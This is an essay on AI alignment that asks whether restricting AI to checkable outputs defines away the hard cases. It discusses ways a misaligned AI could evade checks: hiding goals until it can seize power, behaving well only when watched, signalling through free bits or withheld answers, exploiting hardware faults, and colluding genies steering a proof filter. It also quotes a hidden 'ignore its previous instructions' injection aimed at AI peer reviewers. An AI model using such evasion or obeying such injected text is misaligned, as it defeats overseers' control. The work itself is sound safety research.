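# Does restricting AI to checkable outputs define away the hard cases of alignment?

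## The rule that only checkable outputs are acceptable

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do, or at least try to do, what people want. Part of the difficulty is checking whether a system has done so, which is far easier for some tasks than for others. Suppose a user asks an AI system for the factors of 8,051 and it returns 83 and 97. The user multiplies them, gets 8,051, and knows the answer is correct. The user could check the factors of a six-hundred-digit product of two large primes in the same way. Nobody knows how to factor such a number on ordinary computers in a reasonable time, but any laptop can multiply two proposed factors in an instant.

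Suppose a finance ministry asks another system for a fifty-year economic plan and receives four hundred pages on taxes, ports, schools and debt. Officials can read the plan, redo its sums and look up its figures, but they can't establish that following it will leave the country better off in fifty years. A plan with a ruinous flaw, or one that serves somebody else's interests, might read just like a good one.

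Under the checkability rule, an AI output is acceptable only if an evaluator can check it and it passes the check. The evaluator is the person, group or procedure whose verdict on the output is decisive. The rule lets people use the factors but not the plan. This seems prudent but also a little too easy, since a plan for a whole economy is the kind of output through which a hostile system could do enormous damage, and the rule deals with it by excluding it. The argument for having such a rule starts from what "aligned" means.

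### Two definitions of alignment

Many definitions of alignment are output-based. They count a system as aligned if evaluators approve of its outputs, or would approve of them. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, calls an agent "impact aligned" if it takes no actions that "we would judge to be bad/problematic/dangerous/catastrophic". He uses the same judgement to define "intent alignment", his separate term for aims. An agent is intent aligned if perfect pursuit of the objective it appears to have would be impact aligned. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, describe a cruder version, common in machine learning, which they call Task Reliability. On this version, an AI is aligned if it does what we want, and misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent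 outputs possible. Their example is OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model. The paper describes large language models as "not aligned with their users" because the models could produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text. Output-based definitions are attractive in practice because people can collect outputs, grade them, and train on the grades.

A motivational definition of alignment concerns what the system is trying to do. The usual source is Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which calls an AI, A, aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano gives the example of an assistant that goes out to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, when H prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake, but it is still aligned. On this view, more knowledge or skill would make A a better assistant but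 not a more aligned one. An aligned AI could even overlook a terrible side effect or build an unaligned AI by mistake. Christiano concedes that the definition is "extremely imprecise", partly because nobody is sure what counts as an AI system's motive. He thinks the motive can't simply be inferred from the training objective, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and it would be wrong to conclude that a person has an incentive to maximise it.

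The two kinds of definition disagree in both directions. The apple-buyer has good intentions but does the task badly. Much of the research on catastrophic risk concerns the opposite case. As Jha and colleagues recount, people worry that a capable system with unwelcome goals would have a reason to hide them until humans could no longer interfere. Such a system might do excellent work in the meantime, but it is misaligned in the sense that matters most for the checkability rule, because its aims conflict with those of the people it serves.

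### The missing verdict

An output-based definition works as long as evaluators can reach a verdict, but the ministry's economists don't know whether to approve the fifty-year plan. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, counts this among the ways an evaluation can fail and calls it cluelessness. He distinguishes it from sycophancy, in which an AI plays to the evaluator's biases and the evaluator wrongly approves. Clueless evaluators reach no verdict, so an output-based definition doesn't settle whether the output counts for or against the system that wrote it. Economics is prone to this problem because, as Carlsmith observes, economists often can't run controlled experiments and have to fit curves to whatever data they already have.

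The ministry can't wait to see how the plan turns out, because it has to decide now. Outcomes are also poor evidence of alignment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that an aligned system may cause harm by accident, a misaligned one may happen to cause none, and people can describe almost any harm as "unintended" after the event. Judging by consequences also leaves the time horizon unclear, since a plan might look successful in year ten and disastrous in year forty. The paper prefers the model of negligence law, where courts judge an act by what was knowable in advance. That standard is sensible, but too little about the fifty-year plan is knowable in advance.

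A defender of output-based definitions might appeal to what ideal judges would decide. If a panel of perfectly informed judges with unlimited time would reject the plan, then the plan is bad, whatever today's economists think of it. This fills the gap in theory, but nobody can convene the panel, so the ministry still doesn't know what to do and no developer can train a system on the panel's verdicts. The motivational definition doesn't have this gap, at least in principle, because the system either was or wasn't trying to serve the ministry, however obscure the plan. Somebody would still have to find out which, and outputs are a large part of the evidence.

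Being unable to judge an AI's output usually does no harm. Critics may never settle whether an AI's poem is any good, and no one suffers for it. The hard cases are tasks where the stakes are high and no available evaluator can tell a good output from a harmful one. High stakes alone don't make a case hard. A bridge can kill people, but engineers can calculate its loads. A case can also be hard even when evaluators are confident. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. On a fuzzy task, the evaluators may agree with one another, approve the output, and all be wrong.

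Evaluators had three possible responses to an output: yes, no, and don't know. The checkability rule counts every "don't know" as unacceptable, so every output gets a status. The plan is therefore unacceptable, although nobody has found anything wrong with it. There are other ways to treat a missing verdict, and it matters whether the rule belongs in the definition of alignment or only in a policy on what to use. Something close to the rule has already been seriously proposed. *Provably safe systems* (2023) describes a scheme in which even inscrutable AI systems have to supply mathematical proofs that their recommended actions are safe, and people validate the proofs "independent of the alignment status" of the systems that wrote them. The appeal is that, if the check is good enough, nobody has to know what goals the system has.

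### What a check is

A check is a procedure that passes or fails an output depending on whether the output seems to have some property, such as being two numbers that multiply to a third or a program that sorts lists correctly. A check is sound if it never passes an output that lacks the property, and complete if it never fails an output that has it. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a check that fails everything is sound and a check that passes everything is complete. Checks that are both are rare, but one example is multiplying the proposed factors of 8,051 to see whether they give that number.

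A consistency check is an example of an unsound check. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses tasks on which it is hard or impossible to establish directly whether a model is right, and tests whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. A chess engine gave opposing valuations to equivalent boards. GPT-4 forecast sports records that moved up and down over the years, which a record cannot do. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to the defendant's history. Each of these failures exposes a mistake, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the model is right, because a model can be consistently wrong.

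Interactive theorem provers err by rejecting valid arguments rather than accepting invalid ones. As Asterisk's *Automating Math* explains, a mathematician who writes a proof as code can click a button and learn whether it is correct. But the program will reject a valid argument that skips a step, even one any colleague would accept, until the mathematician fills it in. Wrongly rejecting an output deprives the user of something useful, but wrongly accepting one is worse under the checkability rule because it lets in what the rule exists to keep out.

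The theorem prover also shows why someone would base a policy on checking, since a program that can quickly confirm a proof may be unable to find one. Computer scientists call a class of problems with this property NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is a fairly short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, 83 is the evidence that 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 90. More exactly, there is a checking procedure V such that the answer to a question x is yes if and only if V(x, w) accepts for some certificate w. The length of w and the number of steps V takes may grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of x. The "if and only if" means that some certificate passes when the true answer is yes (completeness), and that no certificate passes when it is no, however cleverly it was constructed (soundness). Whether every problem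 in NP also has a fast method for finding the answer is the P versus NP question, which remains open, though most computer scientists expect the answer to be no.

NP is a poor model for the fifty-year plan for two reasons. First, it guarantees checkable evidence only for "yes" answers. If a delivery firm wants a route through its depots of under 1,000 kilometres, it can check a proposed route by adding up the distances, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that no such route exists. "This plan has no hidden flaw" is also a claim that something doesn't exist. Second, and more basically, NP concerns questions that somebody has already stated precisely, and nobody has written down V for "the country will be better off".

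Whether an output is checkable depends on who is checking it and what resources they are willing to spend. A specialist may be able to verify a new piece of string theory, but a giant team of average online gig workers, to use Carlsmith's example, probably could not.

### Understanding the output, or trusting its source

An evaluator can check the factors of a number without learning anything about how the system found them. Legibility is more demanding, because a legible output must be written so that a human can both follow it and test it. *Interactive AI Alignment* (2023) draws a similar distinction using the example of a user who asks a code-writing AI for a to-do app and gets back dozens or hundreds of lines. The user may want help verifying that the code meets their objectives, or help understanding it, and the paper treats understanding as "a much stronger requirement". Legibility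 is therefore only one way for an output to be checkable. Readable prose alone does not make an output legible. If officials can follow every sentence of the fifty-year plan but can test none of its forecasts, the plan is neither legible nor checkable. The distinction has some practical importance, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting of AI researchers and officials, includes legibility among its ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

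Evaluators can also come to trust an output without examining it much. Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused verification, which checks whether an output has a certain property by examining the output itself, from process-focused verification, which examines whatever produced it. For example, a reader who wants to know if a string theory textbook is accurate can work through its claims, or can rely on peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it.

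On its face, the checkability rule calls only for output-focused verification. Carlsmith observes that pure cases of this are hard to find. His best candidate is factoring, because the factors multiply to the right number or they don't, no matter who supplied them. A detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is so detailed and coherent seems to be judging only the story. But the detective is also assuming that Bob couldn't invent anything so good, which would be false if Bob were a superintelligence. Similarly, a code review that catches innocent bugs but misses deliberately hidden ones is good enough if the employer also has reason to think that the employee isn't hiding any. Carlsmith extends the worry to physical tests. We learn a lot from the usual tests on a solar cell when an ordinary company made it, but perhaps less if an arbitrarily powerful superintelligence designed it to fool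 us.

The soundness of most real checks depends partly on who is trying to get past them. An evaluator who applies the rule to anything less clear-cut than arithmetic is therefore probably relying on some belief about the system's motives or abilities. Avoiding the need for such beliefs was a large part of the rule's appeal.

The rule may avoid the problem of alignment instead of solving it. By definition, no available evaluator can tell good from harmful in a hard case, so an evaluator who applies the rule faithfully excludes every hard case, and the outputs that remain may be ones that few people feared. A misaligned system might also satisfy the rule, because passing a check and writing legibly are both behaviours that a system with hostile aims and enough skill might produce. *Norms at a Price* (2026) bluntly raises this suspicion about current training methods, which reward systems for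 behaviour that scores well. It concludes that until researchers can rule out that systems comply because they recognise an evaluation, gains in compliance should count only as "better passing".

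## Definition of alignment or limit on use

The checkability rule treats a missing verdict as a rejection. As a definition of alignment, it counts a system as aligned only if the evaluator accepts everything the system produces. A lenient output-based definition would ignore missing verdicts and count a system as aligned as long as the evaluator rejects nothing it produces. An idealised output-based definition would use the verdicts of the imaginary panel of perfectly informed judges, who always reach one.

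The wording of a definition doesn't always show whether it is lenient or idealised. Hubinger calls an agent "impact aligned" if it takes no actions that we would judge to be bad. If "would" means "after looking at them", the definition is lenient, because the ministry's economists have looked at the fifty-year plan and reached no judgement. If it means "if we knew everything", the definition is idealised.

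Applying each definition to the same four outputs shows how the definitions differ. Two of the outputs are formal proofs that a theorem prover can check. One is correct and written out in full, and the other contains a false step. The other two outputs are economic plans that no available evaluator can judge, although one would make the country better off and the other would ruin it.

| Output | Actual verdict | Lenient definition | Checkability rule | Idealised definition |
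|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | Accept | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Flawed proof | Reject | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Beneficial plan nobody can judge | None | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Harmful plan nobody can judge | None | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The two definitions and the checkability rule all agree on the proofs. The lenient definition and the checkability rule each misjudge one of the plans. As tests of whether an output is harmless, the lenient definition is unsound because it passes the harmful plan, and the checkability rule is incomplete because it fails the beneficial one. The idealised definition gets both plans right, but only because the example stipulates which one is harmful, and nobody in the ministry could fill in the last column.

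Leniency towards outputs that evaluators cannot judge creates a bad incentive in AI training, although criminal courts reasonably acquit when the evidence is inconclusive. If developers penalise a system only when evaluators reject an output, they will penalise a flawed proof but not an impenetrable plan, however bad the plan is. Training would then push the system towards work that nobody can judge. The checkability rule scores an obscure output as badly as a wrong one. This is probably the best reason to prefer the rule to leniency, and it holds even if the system has no hostile aims.

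The idealised definition is more useful when the idealisation is modest. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith imagines developers who write a set of principles for an AI without noticing that, in some unforeseen situation, following them literally would mean killing everyone. He thinks it safe to say that the developers didn't intend this, since they would have given a clear "no" if the situation had occurred to them. They needed only a little more reflection to reach that verdict, whereas the ministry's economists have already reflected for months and would need to know what happens over the next fifty years.

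### Silence, good plans and hidden aims

A system that never outputs anything is aligned under the checkability rule, since it has no outputs that could fail. A system that answers every request, including the ministry's, by stating that 83 times 97 is 8,051 is also aligned under the rule. The lenient and idealised definitions also pass the silent system, because they also count only faults. But the checkability rule gives a system more reason to stay silent, because it counts an honest attempt at the fifty-year plan as a failure. A motivational definition gives a more sensible result, because an assistant that could help and never does is probably not trying to do what its operator wants.

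One fix is to penalise the AI for withholding answers. *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment*, an online forum post, describes an AI that receives a mathematical statement and returns a proof, a disproof or an admission that it has given up. A theorem prover checks any proof or disproof, and people see only which of the three outcomes occurred. If the axioms are consistent, no statement has both a valid proof and a valid disproof, so the AI can manipulate the result only by withholding an answer. The post therefore says that the operators should shut the AI down if it gives up more than 1% of the time.

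That still leaves the AI free to choose which ten of a thousand answers to withhold, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose them. Most of these choices would make no difference to anyone, but withholding one particular proof might, and the post concedes that the AI could in theory use its 1% to gain power. The cap can also lead the operators to shut down an honest AI. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from a given set of axioms, and mathematicians often can't tell in advance which ones. If the operators ask about too many of these, the AI will exceed the cap without having withheld anything. Penalising an AI for not answering works best when somebody knows that an answer was available.

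As a definition of alignment, the checkability rule not only bars the ministry from using the beneficial plan but makes the system misaligned for having written it, even if the system wanted only to help and the plan would have worked. Whether the system is aligned also depends on who checks the plan. If the ministry hires better economists or buys software that can test long-range forecasts, the plan may become checkable and the system aligned, though nothing inside the system has changed. That dependence makes sense in a rule about use, because what an office can safely use depends on what it can check, but it is odd for a property of an AI system.

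Suppose two systems spend a year factoring numbers, one because it wants to be useful and the other because it is waiting for a chance to seize power. They return the same factors, so any definition of alignment that looks only at the outputs a system has produced will treat them alike. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, a longer draft from 2024, describes a milder case, in which an AI that simply wants to make apples does good work for people who want apples, but keeps making apples after they decide they want oranges.

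A definition of alignment can catch this AI if it also covers what a system would output on other requests, because the evaluator can ask for oranges and check the result. This method works only if some request would make the AI behave differently from a helpful one in a way the evaluator could see. It fails for a system that behaves well whenever anyone can check and badly otherwise, because that system differs from a helpful one only in outputs that the checkability rule would reject from either of them.

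### What the charge hits

People who favor the checkability rule might be defining alignment, proposing a policy of using AI only for checkable outputs, or predicting that AI used this way is safe. The complaint that the rule defines away the hard cases is much stronger against some of these than others.

The objection succeeds if the restriction is meant as a definition of alignment. If a developer announced that its system was aligned, meaning that every output it releases has passed a check, most listeners would take this as reassurance about work nobody can check, such as a fifty-year plan. But the developer could make the announcement without knowing how the system behaves on such work, because it never assigns any. If the system fails at some task, the developer can make it count as aligned again by taking the task off the list, just as a hospital can improve its survival rate by turning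 away the sickest patients.

Restricting AI to checkable outputs limits its use without defining away the hard cases of alignment. For example, a ministry might forbid its officials to act on AI-written economic plans because nobody knows whether such plans are safe or how to make them safe. Under that ban, everyone can still say that the underlying problem is unsolved. Critics may object that the ministry gives up too much, that officials will ignore the ban, or that a rival government won't adopt one. These are serious objections, but they concern lost benefits and enforcement rather than the definition of alignment.

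*Super intelligent AIs that don’t require alignment* predicts that AI used this way is safe, a prediction that might be false. Its author writes of the risk that an AI will give answers that lead to harm, "So instead of solving it, let's dissolve it." The post proposes asking only questions that have one right answer and on which people can catch the AI lying. It never calls the resulting AI aligned, but argues that the AI could be misaligned and still do little damage, and then looks for ways this could go wrong.

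The AI might, for instance, act through something other than its answers. The post describes a system that may only answer yes or no, but that exploits a hardware fault to change another program's memory by running particular instructions on particular processors at particular times. Checking the answers does not protect against this, so the post has to assume perfect security, which it treats as an extremely hard but familiar engineering problem.

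When a question has several right answers, the AI might also choose the one that suits it. To prevent this, the post suggests that the operators hide what the question is about by converting it into a puzzle about matching two networks of points and shuffling the labels at random, so that the AI can't tell what its solution will do in the real world. The post claims that every problem with quickly checkable answers can take this form. Nobody has shown this for the exact matching puzzle it defines, although it is true of the related problem of finding one network inside another. The author can still imagine a failure in which the networks happen to encode the whole of Wikipedia, and the AI decodes it, finds an article about itself that describes a common test problem, and waits for that problem to appear.

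That scenario is far-fetched, and the author has no idea how likely it is. But it is possible, and people could look for evidence about it and take precautions. Nobody can make the prediction of safety true by definition unless they define "safe" as "passed the check". The complaint therefore fails against the prediction too, in most versions, but the prediction needs much more support than the rule provides.

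People may go from restricting a system to checkable work to calling it aligned, through steps that each sound reasonable. A company might at first use its system only for checkable work, as a precaution. After a few years without trouble, staff might start calling the system aligned, and a manager might then ask why an aligned system isn't allowed to write the economic plan. The good record gives little support for lifting the restriction, because it comes entirely from checkable tasks, on which even a hostile system would have had reason to behave well.

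### Limits on use and what they cost

The defender's best reply is that engineers often make things safe by limiting their use. A council that doubts an old bridge may set a ten-tonne weight limit. The limit doesn't make the bridge safe for forty-tonne lorries, and nobody thinks the council is claiming that it does. Similarly, aviation authorities approve many light aircraft on condition that pilots keep them out of icing conditions. If the limits are right and people obey them, the bridge and the aircraft can be used safely for decades. On this view, it is unreasonable to demand that an AI system be trustworthy on every task before anyone may use it to factor numbers.

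This reply seems right about the policy, but it leaves open when a limit is good enough. Carlsmith offers a helpful standard with two parts, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AIs that seek power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. Benefits means gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, which is AI far better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where that is possible. He calls achieving both "victory" and achieving Safety alone "costly non-failure", which he would accept if necessary.

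Carlsmith uses "access" to mean that some people can get the benefits if they choose. If they could have used AI to cure cancer and decided against it, they still had access. So the ministry's reason for following the checkability rule matters. If it could safely get a good plan from an AI but prefers to leave such decisions to elected politicians, it still has access to that benefit. If it refuses AI-written plans because it can't tell a good one from a ruinous one, it doesn't have access, at least by that route.

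By Carlsmith's standard, excluding a task counts as an answer if people can get most of what it offered in some other way. He says that people have "handled" the alignment problem, rather than solved it, if they build superintelligent agents and avoid losing control but can't safely use the agents' main beneficial abilities. One of his examples is an agent that is safe only for a limited set of tasks, such as mathematical research, and the checkability rule would leave people in much the same position. Handling the problem still allows what he calls victory if other kinds of labour can do the remaining work, such as fast AI agents that are only somewhat better than humans, or people with enhanced cognition. These might be slower or more expensive, but he requires only roughly comparable benefits.

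The silent system does badly here, as it should. Carlsmith's notes include an extreme version, in which the makers of a superintelligence lock it in a secure box and never interact with it. They avoid a takeover but get nothing useful from it.

Carlsmith can count a limit on use as progress because his standard describes the situation people end up in, whatever the AI's motives. In his notes, he considers the alignment problem solved even if AIs don't share human values, provided people keep control and get the kinds of work they need. He admits that this definition is "somewhat deviant". Under it, a limit can help solve the alignment problem without making any AI more aligned, just as a posted weight limit can help prevent a bridge from collapsing without making it stronger.

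Carlsmith's standard doesn't strictly require checking, either. If an AI does what people want and never tries to take over, they have succeeded, whether or not they had good reason to expect it. He calls proceeding without justified confidence a "cross-your-fingers" strategy and expects such strategies to be unfortunately common. The checkability rule would forbid them, but it would also forbid some reasonable bets. For example, the ministry might one day have strong grounds for trusting the AI that wrote the plan, even though it still couldn't verify the plan by reading it.

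The comparison with bridges also has weaknesses. A weighbridge shows whether a lorry is under the limit, and the lorry can't try to influence the result, as an AI might. Evaluators have no such instrument for deciding whether they can judge an output, and on fuzzy tasks they may not notice when they can't.

The limit also has to last. People who forgo the benefits of AI may later lose control of the situation to someone less cautious. Carlsmith worries that Safety without Benefits may not be sustainable for this reason, since advanced AI might help avoid disaster. He calls this kind of help "transition benefits" and cares about it most. It includes designing safe successors to current systems, dealing with the risks that incautious developers create, and making wise decisions that depend on hard ethical questions. Several of these tasks look at least as hard to check as an economic plan.

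Each run of the superhuman theorem-proving AI yields at most one bit of information, and the post predicts that somebody else would build a superhuman AI without such limits before anyone could make this scheme practical. It concludes that schemes of this kind won't be a practical solution while developers are racing each other.

### A restriction declared in advance

Researchers often restrict a problem to make progress on it, and they can do so without defining anything away. Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment*, for example, considers only low-stakes situations, where we care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions. All that matters is the AI's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This assumes that AI systems can't seize resources or corrupt their own training before anyone corrects them.

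He also states the goal mathematically. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of what follows if the AI outputs y at step t and behaves as an aligned system at every later step. Let ρ be a bound on how much any single output can change Uₜ, and let k be the number of steps before the AI has been trained on the latest data. Over T steps, the AI should fall short of an equally capable aligned model by an amount that grows no faster than ρk√T.

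This bound comes from adding up the losses at each step. At step t, the AI produces yₜ, and the aligned model would have produced aₜ. Because Uₜ assumes good behaviour from the next step onwards, Uₜ(yₜ) equals Uₜ₊₁(aₜ₊₁). The terms in between cancel, so the total shortfall is the sum of Uₜ(aₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ) over all the steps. No term is larger than ρ, so an AI that never learned could fall short by as much as ρT. Retraining should bring this down to the order of √T. Theorists can prove bounds of this kind for convex learning problems. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, but Christiano argues less formally that they should behave in a similar way.

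If T rises from 10,000 decisions to 1,000,000, the permitted total shortfall grows tenfold while the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, so the permitted average shortfall per decision falls to a tenth of what it was. The guarantee is worthless if one output can destroy everything of value, because ρ is then as large as everything at stake and the bound allows the catastrophe.

Christiano divides the full alignment problem roughly into low stakes and "handling catastrophes", and says he starts with low stakes partly because he knows how to define it. Low-stakes alignment can't be harder than the whole problem, and someone who gets stuck on it would probably have got stuck anyway. One commenter on his post declared victory on low-stakes alignment. That may be too optimistic, but the name at least makes clear that high-stakes cases are left out. Supporters of the checkability rule could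 be equally clear by saying that they have a way to use AI for checkable tasks but no way yet to use it for the rest.

Christiano also asks whether his own assumption dismisses the central concerns about AI, and thinks it doesn't. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. AI could still cause enormous trouble there if people couldn't understand what it was doing, because things could get worse gradually.

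His restriction therefore keeps the tasks that people can't judge and excludes those where a single mistake could be fatal. The checkability rule does the reverse, allowing an AI to design a bridge but not to write a trivial memo that nobody can assess. Either restriction alone excludes the hard cases. Adopting the ministry's fifty-year economic plan in small, reversible steps and watching the results might not make it a low-stakes case. Christiano concedes that the best decision may depend on facts about which nobody gets feedback for years, and such a plan depends on many of them.

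## What a passed check settles and what it leaves open

The checkability rule is most convincing when the output is a formal proof and a computer does the checking. As long as the theorem prover is sound, we can accept the proof without knowing what its author wanted. In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a genie that can answer only by pointing to evidence that would convince any competent person, "with no further need to trust the genie". He considers asking it for the crash site of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 or a sketch of how to settle P versus NP.

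But the system still decides which proof to hand over, and a valid proof can contain a good deal besides the theorem.

### Counting the free bits

Suppose N different outputs would pass a check and the system can find all of them. Choosing one gives the system control of log₂ N bits, where one bit is a choice between two options. For example, if a user asks for the prime factors of 8,633, smaller one first and in ordinary digits, only "89, 97" passes. N is 1 and log₂ 1 is 0, so the system controls only whether to answer.

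A request for a program that sorts lists leaves the system more choice. Two programs can sort equally well but use different variable names or carry out some steps in a different order. Ten independent two-way choices give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, passing programs, so the system has 10 free bits. These add up across answers, so a hundred such requests give it 1,000 free bits, enough to spell out a 125-character message. A system can also send information by withholding answers. The theorem-proving AI that could choose which ten of a thousand answers to withhold had about 78 free bits, although it could never get a false theorem past the prover.

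The number of free bits limits how much difference a hostile chooser can make. Suppose one of the 1,024 sorting programs also deletes the user's backups. A system that picked at random would return that program once in 1,024 times on average, while a hostile system would return it every time. If h of the N passing outputs are harmful, a random pick does harm with probability h/N, and a hostile system can raise this to 1 at most. Since h is at least 1 whenever harm is possible, hostility multiplies the probability by no more than N, which is 2ᵇ for a system with b free bits. When there are no free bits, as in factoring 8,633, hostility can't make harm any more likely.

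Most useful outputs have far more than 10 free bits, and people already exploit similar freedom in their own work. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an instruction that the research sleuth Nick Brown found in a preprint's figure. It was in tiny type, in exactly the colour of the graph, and told any AI system a peer reviewer might be using to ignore its previous instructions and review the paper favourably. The instruction had no bearing on whether the paper's results were right, but its author had used a part of the paper that reviewers weren't assessing to influence their assessment.

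How much the choices a check leaves open matter depends on how people use the output. Mathematicians who only want to know whether a theorem is true can run the theorem prover and delete the proof unread, so the author's other choices don't affect them. A company that asked for a sorting program has to run the whole program, so any choice the author made in writing it can affect the company.

### Christiano's genie

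Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) tries to get answers from an openly hostile AI without giving it any free bits. He presents the AI as a genie far more intelligent than all human scientists combined, which wants to destroy civilisation. It sits in a bottle and can affect the world only by sending messages through a filter, which the bottle's owner can program. The owner can destroy the genie, or release it into another world from which it can't reach humans. The genie wants to be released more than it wants anything else, including the end of civilisation. The owner can summon as many new genies as necessary.

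Christiano first considers a filter that lets through only messages that solve a stated problem, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis. The owner would destroy any genie that didn't provide a solution. Christiano rejects this idea because a valid proof might also encode a threat that tricks people into giving the genie more influence. A program that correctly predicts how galaxies move might also be a destructive AI.

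His second idea is for the filter to hide the solution and report only whether the genie found one. The filter accepts messages for, say, ten minutes and reports exactly when the time is up, so the genie can't signal through its timing and controls only one bit of output. The genie also can't fake a success, because the filter reports success only if it has received a valid proof. The genie can lie only by withholding a proof it could have given, and the owner destroys the genie if it does.

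A yes or no from one genie isn't worth much, but a long series of genies can spell out a whole proof:

1. The owner asks a genie for a proof that is one bit long. If it fails, the owner asks a new genie for a proof two bits long, and carries on until some genie succeeds, perhaps at ten million bits.
2. The owner then asks a new genie for a proof of that length beginning with 0. If that one fails, the next has to find a proof beginning with 1.
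3. The owner extends the successful beginning by one bit at a time in the same way, until the whole proof is known.

The result is the shortest proof the genies could find and, among proofs of that length, the first in dictionary order. If every genie has done its best, none of them controls which valid proof the owner receives. As a commenter called jimrandomh explained, the proof checker already rules out incorrect answers, and this procedure is meant to guard against a correct one with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you".

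This procedure takes about two questions per bit, so a ten-million-bit proof would use up some twenty million genies. That is still far better than trying every string of ten million bits, and Christiano also sketches a shortcut. The owner can find the length of the shortest proof by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, which takes about 40 questions for lengths of up to a trillion bits (roughly 2⁴⁰). The owner then requires the proof to satisfy k extra constraints, each chosen at random so that half of all possible proofs satisfy it. If N proofs were valid to begin with, about N/2ᵏ of them satisfy all k constraints. When k is close to log₂ N, only one or two proofs remain, and finding the right k takes at most another 40 or so questions. The last genie has to send its whole proof through the filter, but by then only one message it can send will pass. A trillion-bit proof therefore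 takes about 80 questions in total, and the owner gets a random valid proof instead of the first in dictionary order.

Christiano later added a note to *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* saying, "This scheme doesn't work at all." The problem was the assumption that a genie will always hand over a proof to save itself, not the filter. Several commenters doubted that assumption. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the genies could predict one another's decisions and so coordinate without communicating. A commenter called jsteinhardt suggested that they could all settle on the first proof in dictionary order that contains some harmful message, and report failure whenever a question would lead the owner to any other proof.

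Christiano first replied that this would require some genies to sacrifice themselves, because a genie that reports failure is destroyed and nothing the others do afterwards can help it. He later added a note referring readers to two commenters, Wei Dai and cousin_it, for the reasons this reply fails. Wei Dai suggested that the genies might commit to cooperating before any of them had found a proof, when none of them knew whether it would win or lose. People buy fire insurance for a similar reason, though most of them lose money on it. Cousin_it worried that an AI that considers a very wide range of worlds it might be in could work out from its own programming that humans run many AIs in boxes, and conspire with the others. Christiano adds the example of an AI that wants someone to press its reward button but passes up the chance, because it suspects that it is in a simulation and that the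 real button will be pressed only if it holds back. He concedes that nobody knows how to prove that a rational agent would behave as his scheme requires.

These scenarios are very speculative, and it would be reasonable to doubt that any real AI will bargain with copies of itself in this way. They matter here because they change the number of free bits. Genies that each do their best have no influence over which proof comes out, but genies that act together can steer the owner's search to any valid proof by reporting failure until the questions reach it, which gives them back all log₂ N bits. So the same perfect filter can leave the genies with no free bits or with thousands, depending on what they want and what they believe about each other.

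One commenter, RolfAndreassen, asked how people could build a filter that recognises a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but that a much smarter genie couldn't manipulate. Part of the answer is that proof checkers can be quite short. Jsteinhardt took one error per 10,000 lines as the standard for very good code, and at that rate a 1,000-line checker has about a 10% chance of containing an error. Most errors wouldn't let a false proof through, but a superintelligence might find one that did. Christiano and others corrected another commenter, who had argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes a secure filter impossible. The theorem limits what a program can prove, but a checker only has to go through the proof it is given.

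### Questions with one right answer

*Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment*, a forum post that offers to "dissolve" the alignment problem, argues that an AI can act on bad values only if it has some freedom in how it responds. The post's two conditions, a single right answer and a way to catch lies, are meant to remove that freedom.

Factoring meets both conditions, but few people need superintelligent help with factoring alone. The author wanted a single type of problem that always has one right answer and that people could use to express every other problem with quickly checkable answers, but didn't know of one. As a fallback, the post proposes shuffled network puzzles, which leave the AI its free bits but are meant to keep it from knowing how to use them.

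The post gives an example of what an AI could do with free bits. Someone asks for a program that sorts a list, together with a proof that it sorts correctly. The AI returns a program that sorts the list, as proved, but also starts a nuclear war.

Two people replied at length to *Super intelligent AIs that don’t require alignment*. One thought shuffling would be rather pointless if the AI knew enough about the world to predict which puzzles people would give it. They would prefer an AI with a narrow goal, such as finding the simplest proof, and no interest in controlling the future, but warned that it is easier to reward an AI for acting this way in training than to get one that really has such a goal. The other pointed out that the AI's answers can affect its own hardware and that it might find a way to fool the theorem prover, and concluded that building a safe superintelligent solver "requires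 solving AI alignment in the first place". That conclusion seems too strong for a machine that only factors numbers, because its aims can't affect the content of its answers. It is much more plausible for a general-purpose solver, since nearly every request worth making has many answers that would pass the check.

### What the specification omits

Two things go wrong in the story of the sorting program. The AI picks a terrible program from the many that would pass the check. The specification (the list of properties the check covers) also requires only that the program sort lists, so a program that sorts lists and starts a war fully meets it.

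Reducing the AI's freedom and improving the specification are different remedies. The user could reduce the AI's freedom by picking a passing program at random, as in Christiano's shortcut, which works well if few of these programs are harmful. Or the user could add to the specification, for instance by requiring a proof that the program touches nothing except the list. If a specification covered everything people care about, every passing output would be acceptable, so the AI could do no harm with its free bits, however many it had.

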